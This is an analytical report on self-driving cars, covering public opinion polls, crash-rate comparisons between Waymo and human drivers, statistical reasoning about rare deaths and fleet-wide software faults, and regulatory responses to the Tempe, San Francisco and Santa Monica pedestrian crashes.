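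Training in weighing evidence doesn't seem to remove bias against self-driving vehicles. Rachlinski and Wistrich collected data from 967 trial judges for *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* and found that they had this bias. Agency staff and council members may well share it, though the study didn't include them.

People also apply one machine's failure to other machines. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), using 13 preregistered studies (the plans were published beforehand). The 3,724 participants read about errors in public services, made by either an algorithm or a person. They were more inclined to expect a similar failure from another algorithm after an algorithm's error than from another person after a person's error. The researchers attribute this to people thinking of algorithms as all alike and of humans as varied.

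It is reasonable to infer from one car's failure that others in its fleet could fail the same way, because they run the same software. The inference is weaker between companies, since a failure at Cruise, whose cars no longer operate, is not direct evidence about Waymo's software. But Changing Lanes argues that different companies' cars share a weakness in sensing what is right beside or underneath them. If so, people have some reason to connect a Cruise crash with a Waymo one.

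### How safe people want the cars to be

In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) found that people wanted more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver. They attributed this partly to general distrust of algorithms and partly to people overestimating their own driving. People who thought they drove more safely wanted more safety from the car.

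In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that participants in China and South Korea required self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When the researchers gave both kinds of vehicle the same safety record, people still accepted less risk from the self-driving one. Lower trust, rather than stronger negative feelings, explained the difference.

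Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. By that measure they are five times as safe, so on the company's own figures they already meet the standard. Yet YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 American adults, found that only 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, while 65% thought the average person was safer. When asked to compare a driverless car with their own driving, 72% chose their own. Most people have either not heard the company's statistic, forgotten it or not believed it.

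### Polls in San Francisco

Incidents don't seem to have done lasting damage to public opinion in San Francisco, where residents have lived with robotaxis longer than almost anyone and have seen many of the failures at close range. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), published by a local political advocacy group, reports that support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Opposition fell from 51% to 29%, and strong opposition from 35% to 16%. For the second poll, the firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Changing Lanes and others who repeat these figures have misdated that poll to July 2024.

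The first poll took place just before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the most serious robotaxi incident the city had seen, and support was higher in the second poll nearly two years later. Support could have dropped temporarily in between, and Cruise's departure may have made people more comfortable with the remaining cars. When GrowSF asked 539 supporters for their reasons, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human driving. Some may have had Waymo's statistics in mind, and others may have ridden in the cars or watched them stop at crossings.

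The second poll also came three months before the cat's death, so it can't show how that incident affected opinion. GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* include no question on robotaxis. The San Francisco Chronicle surveyed 1,077 registered voters about them in 2026, after the cat's death and the December power cut. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

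The drop from 67% to 42% reflects differences in the polls' questions and answer options, not a fall in support. GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars and offered no "mixed" answer. In both polls, favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 2.3 to one. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that support collapsed after October 2025.

### National polls

Outside the cities with robotaxis, opinion is much colder, and national polls have changed little. Gallup found in October 2025 that 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car, the same as in 2018. Seven years of crashes and improving safety figures had apparently offset each other, or most people hadn't noticed them. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), 5% had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one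 (Bishop, 2026).

Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people are more accepting of robotaxis in cities where Waymo operates than in cities it hasn't entered. In YouGov's May survey, 22% of people in the West, where Waymo has its longest-running services, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast.

Personal experience may help to reconcile the polls with the memory experiments, because a ride to work is also a story, with a place, a time and distinctive details. People in San Francisco can weigh dozens of dull trips against one dreadful video, while people in Boston know driverless cars mainly from the video.

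Familiarity with driverless cars doesn't persuade everyone that they are safe. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that only 9% of 1,280 residents rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. The same residents rated them second only to private cars for safety from harassment and crime. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company had worsened, even as more of them considered using it.

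### Who reacts to an incident

The public's wish for regulation doesn't depend on the latest incident. In the May survey, 71% of Americans wanted driverless cars more heavily regulated and 6% wanted less regulation. A majority (51%) opposed driverless taxis in their own town, and 31% favoured them. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala), a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found that 74% thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Even in Texas, where state law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars, a June poll described in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) found support for both self-driving vehicles and stronger safety standards.

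An official who proposes new rules after an incident therefore doesn't need it to change anybody's mind. Many voters already agree, though most probably aren't thinking about the subject. The incident gives officials and organised groups an occasion to raise the subject, and those groups often had their reasons beforehand. In KQED's account of the cat's death, the editor Joe Eskenazi called the fight over local control "a proxy war between the technology companies and the Teamsters unions", which represent many professional drivers. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes ride-hail drivers who said Waymo was ruining their business and cited the December power cut as evidence that its cars weren't ready.

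San Francisco's polls fit this account better than they fit a citywide cascade. Anonymous opinion was milder than the public debate, as the cascade theory predicts if people are hiding their doubts. But the loudest critics were drivers, union officials and politicians with declared interests, and there is little reason to think they privately disagreed with what they said. In the Chronicle's poll, 30% of self-described progressives viewed the cars negatively and 25% positively, while moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%. So a politician whose voters are mostly progressive can respond to an incident without misreading them, whatever the city as a whole thinks.

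No poll asked San Franciscans the same question just before and just after an incident, so polls could have missed a brief surge of anger. Such a surge would matter mostly to an agency that can act immediately, such as the DMV.

Campaigners can also use incidents that happened far away. In September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed that every self-driving car carry a paid, licensed driver. At last report, Waymo had fewer than ten cars in the area, each with a person in the driver's seat. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited San Francisco's power cut and the Pew poll on Americans' discomfort in describing the case for the ordinance. Few people in Minneapolis could have compared these with an ordinary robotaxi ride of their own.

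## What the safety statistics show, and what one incident can add

Crash records from the cities where Waymo operates suggest that driverless cars are safer than the average human driver, though most Americans believe the opposite. Waymo is no longer the only one analysing these records. The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets but still inconclusive for deaths.

### The insurers' study

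The fullest outside comparison is *Rise of the Machines: Crash Experiences of Highly Automated Vehicles and Human Drivers* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, released it in July 2026.

The main difficulty in comparing the safety of robotaxis and human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. Since 2021 a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact. With human drivers, more than half of all crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. Comparing raw counts therefore makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

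To get around this, the researchers took 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped cases on private property, cases with a person driving and cases that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

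Of those crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The human crash rate came from police records for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
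|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hit the car in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

A value of 1 means that Waymo's cars and human drivers crash equally often per mile. The interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Waymo's cars very rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers still run into them. The table is almost no use for cyclists, because three crashes are consistent with both a rate well below the human one and a rate more than three times as high.

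Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles.

### Waymo's own figures and the insurance claims

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

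Intersections accounted for the largest share of the reduction in injury crashes, a little under half. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404. It also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65, which largely makes up for the IIHS study having only three cyclist crashes. Waymo did least well in rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. These made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

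Waymo's method comes from papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, mostly by its own staff. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage data, and also finds relatively few intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

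The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same areas, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims help show who was at fault, because a liability insurer normally pays when its customer was at fault, while Waymo's crash figures count every collision.

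Other insurers want more data before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that their trade association, NAMIC, is asking for credible claims data on how often and how badly automated cars crash, why they crash, and what repairs cost.

### How the human benchmark works

The two comparisons use different human crash rates for San Francisco. The IIHS comparison uses 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high.

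Part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is about 1.5 times the police count. Geography explains much of the rest. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo starts from county records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

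Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since a car that works downtown should be compared with other cars downtown, but it also produces a larger reduction. A rough test of how much the weighting matters is to compare Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with the IIHS's uncorrected human rate for all its cities (1.49). The periods and cities don't match exactly, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo, yet its rate is still 55% lower. The choice of benchmark therefore affects how large Waymo's advantage is much more than whether it has one.

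Amateur comparisons often use the human rate of crashes per mile when they should use the rate of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.5 would wrongly look worse than human drivers if compared with 1.9.

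### What the critics dispute

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks Waymo overstates its results. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he wrote that it will take years to know the net effect on safety at scale, and that Waymo's numbers don't apply to other companies. In the meantime, he expects the public to compare robotaxis with people "incident-by-incident", which he considers a valid comparison, unlike the statistical one.

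He is clearly right about other companies. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage, and they too limited their conclusion to the cars they studied. Their sample included 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, but without enough published mileage, nobody outside the company can compare its record with that of human drivers. Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe Tesla's or Zoox's cars are.

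His broader claim is harder to accept now that outside researchers have found a large safety advantage with a different method. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted an observer who wished someone other than Waymo would do the analysis, but noted that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS has since done its own analysis, though it still relied on mileage from Waymo and on crash descriptions that companies wrote and partly redacted.

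Several narrower objections concern what the rates leave in or out:

- Empty cars. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show about the same reduction.
- Who counts as a human driver. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Beating them does not make a car "safe", as the IIHS researchers point out, and nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their rate.
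- Mixed software. Waymo pools every version of its software since the service began. A total can hide a bad release, although recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast.
- Road type. Both comparisons cover surface streets only. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so its published rates could tell the California DMV nothing directly about the freeways it closed to the company in November 2026.

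Such comparisons can produce very different results, as a dispute in New York shows. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects this. Waymo's figures imply one such crash in roughly 90 million miles, while its benchmark for human drivers is one in about 5 million. If Impact NYC were right and using the same definition, New York's for-hire drivers would have to be about twenty times as safe as those average drivers. It is more likely that the definitions differ.

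### Deaths

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, has argued that robotaxi fleets have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths. Statistical methods for rare events can be used to check whether that is still true.

If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate λ per mile, the number in N miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

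$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

A clean record is always possible by luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the 50 million miles that the IIHS studied. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is therefore 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. In the same places, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one.

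Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. The paper used this reasoning to estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the national rate at the time. The national rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). About 100 people now die on American roads each day, or roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, their 271.3 million miles would also give an upper bound of 1.1.

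But they have been in some. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, but since its data imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, the number of fatal ones is probably two or three. Each one loosens the bound:

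| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Best estimate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The IIHS figure of 2.2 is the right comparison for this table, because both count vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. The national rate of 1.1 counts deaths and includes freeways and country roads. With two or three fatal crashes, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is between a third and a half of the human rate, but the upper bound is slightly above the human rate.

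The data therefore don't yet settle the fatality question, but they come close. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result. Its cars covered roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and another 100 million without a fatal crash would lower the bound for three crashes to just below 2.2. Waymo also has results from simulating its own software, which are weaker evidence than miles on the road. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

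### What crash rates leave out

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may seriously harm someone in a burning building some streets away, but no crash report will mention the car because it hit nothing. A car that drives into a closed lane and gets out again isn't counted in the injury rate either, even if workers had to jump aside.

The figures also leave out some collisions. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police databases have the same limit. The company counts a crash if a driver hits a stalled Waymo, but not if the driver swerves around it and hits a third car. The headline measures count injured people and airbag deployments, so they don't include an animal's death.

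The safety statistics leave out near misses, both for human drivers and for driverless cars. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes clips, published by Waymo, of its cars stopping for a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked car and for a cyclist who crossed against a red light. Waymo chose the clips, and they show danger that other people created. A useful near-miss rate would also need to include the near misses that Waymo's cars created.

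California's new reporting rules will help officials track stalls and hard braking, but officials won't be able to compare the results with human driving, because nobody records how often ordinary drivers do things like block a fire station. They can still compare one company with another, or the same company from month to month.

Crash rates also don't show when incidents happen. A thousand cars stalling in one evening, during a power cut, could close a city's streets to ambulances, while the same number spread over a year would be a nuisance. The Poisson calculation assumes that events are independent, but cars that share software and a remote support centre can all fail at once.

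### How one incident can reveal a fleet-wide fault

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, so the crashes didn't raise the injury rate. But Waymo found that its software had misjudged how the pickup would move, and it issued a recall to correct the software across its fleet. This was a fleet-wide fault, meaning a defect in software or procedures that all the cars in a fleet share.

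Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so even an incident that injured someone would raise the rate only from 0.671 to 0.675 per million miles. A fourth serious crash would leave Waymo's serious-crash rate about 93% below that of human drivers.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a very different answer to the question of whether the fleet has a fault. Suppose a robotaxi meets an unusual layout of barriers and drives into the closed lane. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

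- Before the incident, an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the software has a fault with this layout.
- With the fault, a car enters the closed lane 1 time in 5.
- Without it, a car does so 1 time in 10,000, through some freak combination of events.

The incident is 2,000 times as likely if there is a fault (0.2 divided by 0.0001). Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by that ratio:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.2}{0.0001} \approx 41$$

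Odds of 41 to 1 are a probability of about 98%, so a single harmless event has made a remote possibility nearly certain without changing the crash rate.

This holds only if the fleet had never met the layout before. Every earlier car that got through safely is evidence against the fault, because a faulty car would have had only an 80% chance of doing so. After *n* safe encounters, the odds shrink by a factor of about 0.8 to the power *n*:

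| Earlier safe encounters with the same layout | Probability of the fault after one failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.06% |

This calculation depends on how often the cars have met the same situation, so it doesn't use the 271 million miles. Fifty safe encounters practically rule out the fault, but even a million miles on other streets provide no evidence about it.

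The result depends on the assumptions. If the engineer had started from a 0.1% chance of a fault, one failure in a first encounter would have raised it to 67%. Faults that rarely cause failures are harder to rule out. If a faulty car went wrong only 1 time in 100, the probability of a fault would still be about 55% after fifty safe encounters and one failure.

Among human drivers, the nearest equivalent is a badly designed junction, where several crashes by unrelated people lead engineers to look at the road.

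### When an incident deserves more weight than the rate

An incident should outweigh the rate when its cause is probably something the whole fleet shares and the fleet has little experience of the situation. The urgency then depends on how many failures to expect before a repair:

$$\text{expected failures} = P(\text{fault}) \times \text{encounters} \times \text{failure rate}$$

In the example, if the fleet will meet the barriers 500 times next month and the chance of a fault is 98%, the expected number of further cars the fault sends into the closed lane is about 98. After fifty safe encounters, that number falls to 0.06. Officials also have to consider how bad each failure could be. Ninety-eight cars stuck beside a kerb may justify a warning, and even one or two among workers on a freeway could justify a closure.

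By this test, a crash in which someone rear-ends a Waymo waiting at a red light gives a regulator almost no reason to act, however bad the video looks, while the towed pickup in Phoenix gave a strong one. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging whether robotaxis are safer than people on average, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to leave cars with a particular fault on the road.

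Schneier quotes an argument that makes the same point with medicine. A drug company can't dismiss a death in a cancer trial by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is apt, but the statistics still matter. Drug regulators accept a medicine that harms some patients if it helps many more, and they also investigate whether the drug caused a particular death. Trials are stopped in response to signs of an unexpected danger, which may appear while the average result is still good.

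The company holds most of the information needed to tell whether its software would fail again in the same situation. It knows how many times its cars have met that situation and can replay the incident in simulation. A regulator that asks only for the crash rate after an incident will usually get a reassuring number that doesn't bear on the fault. The regulator would learn more by asking how often the fleet has met the same situation on the same software, and what happened each time.

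The same question arises after a repair, because new software has no track record in the situation the old version failed to handle, and a fix for one layout of barriers may not work for the next. The evidence for lifting a restriction has to come from tests and encounters after the update, since the fleet's earlier mileage adds very little.

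## Three pedestrians, three outcomes: Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica

Self-driving cars hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in San Francisco in 2023 and in Santa Monica in 2026. The woman in Tempe died, and Arizona barely changed its rules. The woman in San Francisco survived, and the company whose car dragged her lost its permit and later shut down its robotaxi business. The girl in Santa Monica got up and walked to the kerb, and California left the company's permits alone. The severity of the injuries explains only part of the difference in how the states responded.

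### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, had an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary, so it was not a robotaxi.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but can't make rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber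 had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Several of Uber's decisions had made the Tempe crash more likely. The company switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked the camera footage that showed whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight as contributing factors.

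The department had few means of overseeing the tests. A 2015 executive order let companies test cars with or without a person inside, as long as somebody, on board or elsewhere, could direct the car if necessary. A second order, which Governor Doug Ducey signed 17 days before the crash, asked companies running empty cars to state in writing that they met certain conditions, such as having insurance and a car that could bring itself to a safe stop. The department had no procedure for checking these statements. Uber kept a person in the car, so it didn't have to file a statement.

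Eight days after the crash, Governor Ducey directed Arizona's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing indefinitely and told the company's chief executive that the video of the crash was "disturbing and alarming", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). Yet Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, described him as a supporter of the technology who favoured light regulation to attract companies and well-paid jobs. The decision did not affect the other companies testing in Arizona, but it hurt Uber, which kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars and a staff of hundreds in the state, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

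The rules that had let Uber test stayed in place. In October 2018 Ducey set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and help the state develop policy recommendations. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB still criticised Arizona for its "inaction". It recommended that the state require every company testing these cars to submit an application, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it before issuing a permit. It also asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory.

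Herzberg's death meets Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, and Arizona could have copied California, which already required test permits. But the governor had built his policy on having fewer rules than other states. Suspending only Uber let him respond to the video without giving up that policy, and there was less pressure to do anything else once its cars were off the roads.

Tempe did change the street, which it controlled. Herzberg had started to cross from a wide central reservation with a decorative brick layout that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks and put up more signs against crossing, although the records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years.

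Uber itself made the most detailed changes, which did not bind any other company. It resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car, longer training, Volvo's emergency braking left on and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with its newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

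### San Francisco, August to October 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already carry passengers around the clock for free, according to *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Cruise had charged for some rides since 2022, so the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) expanded its existing paid service, while *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave Waymo its first permit to charge for driverless rides.

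The commission approved both expansions because the companies had met its existing requirements. San Francisco had wanted it to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion. The city then asked the commission to put the approvals on hold, arguing that it would "suffer serious harm". Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

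This account of the next events comes mainly from the DMV's suspension order and a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Luu set out the report's timeline in detailed notes.

- 2 October, 9:29 pm: A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and drove away. She had stepped out against a red light, though the police considered the driver most at fault. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet further, at up to 7 mph, with her underneath.
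- 3 October, before dawn: Cruise issued a press statement at 12:53 am that blamed the Nissan. At 3:45 am an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping. Around 6:45 am, senior leaders discussed whether to correct the statement or give journalists the full video, and decided to do neither.
- 3 October, daytime: Cruise employees briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and the highway patrol. By then more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it at these meetings.
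- 6 October: *Forbes* reported that the car had dragged the woman, citing a local politician.
- 10 October: The DMV asked for more complete video. It received the full recording on 13 October.
- 16 October: NHTSA opened an inquiry into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians.
- 24 October: The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing.

An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the car moved because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the system failed to register that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to Luu's notes, the car could have gone as far as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the system treated the difference in wheel speeds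 as a sensor failure.

Every Cruise car could have made the same mistake, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 of them. The DMV could see the danger without a crash rate, and its order doesn't cite one. The rate would have been of little use anyway, because this was Cruise's first injury to a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles. Waymo's human benchmark implies about 1.7 such injuries over 5 million miles, so one injury is consistent with Cruise being safer than human drivers, equally safe or less safe.

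### Did Cruise lose its permit for the harm or for hiding it?

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public, because pulling over with a person under the car increased the risk of further injury. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information at the meeting on 3 October by leaving out the car's second movement. Either ground was enough for a suspension under the DMV's rules.

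The DMV says the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise played, or tried to play, the full 45 seconds, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's employees had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions afterwards. At a fourth meeting that afternoon, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly. Cruise's employees again didn't mention the dragging, but the officials saw it and asked about it.

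Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise published the firm's main findings, in which it called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". The review was too limited to show that poor disclosure fully explained the suspension. Cruise had hired the firm to examine how its staff dealt with officials, and the review didn't assess whether the cars were safe. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and no regulators.

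Even without the omission, the software fault was probably serious enough to justify some restriction. A car that drives off with an injured person underneath it can turn a survivable crash into a fatal one, and on 24 October Cruise hadn't yet recalled the software. But the omission also gave the DMV less reason to trust a repair. A company can fix a software error in weeks, but its regulator then has to rely on the company's word or data that the fix works. The department said in its order that it couldn't evaluate the cars properly without full information from Cruise.

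The DMV's earlier behaviour also suggests that the omission made its response harsher. After the fire engine collision in August, the DMV had asked for a smaller fleet and left the permit in place. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the October injuries were much worse.

Cruise's financial penalties were almost entirely for what it had told officials. In December 2023 the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it had given incomplete information and made misleading public comments. Cruise faced a fine of up to $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). It settled with the CPUC for $112,500 the following year. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. These amounts were small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

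The loss of trust hurt Cruise far more. It paused driving nationwide, its chief executive and chief product officer resigned, and in December it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It never got its California driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The October crash wasn't the only reason for the company's end, but a business is much harder to defend to a parent company after losing a year of paid service in its main city.

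### Suspending a permit as a way to regulate

A suspension is California's fastest formal response. One official can sign the order, and it applies immediately. Cruise had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but asking for one would not have paused the suspension. The police could impound any car the company ran in violation of the order. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected its deficiencies before it could get its permits back. The DMV let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

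The company therefore has to prove that its cars are safe, and the regulator doesn't need to show that the fleet crashes more often than human drivers do. But a company with a good overall record can lose its entire service over one fault, and its passengers may go back to cars that are more dangerous on average. Restricting the cars only in the situation where the software fails would avoid some of that loss. This wouldn't have worked well for Cruise, because a pedestrian can end up under a car on any street.

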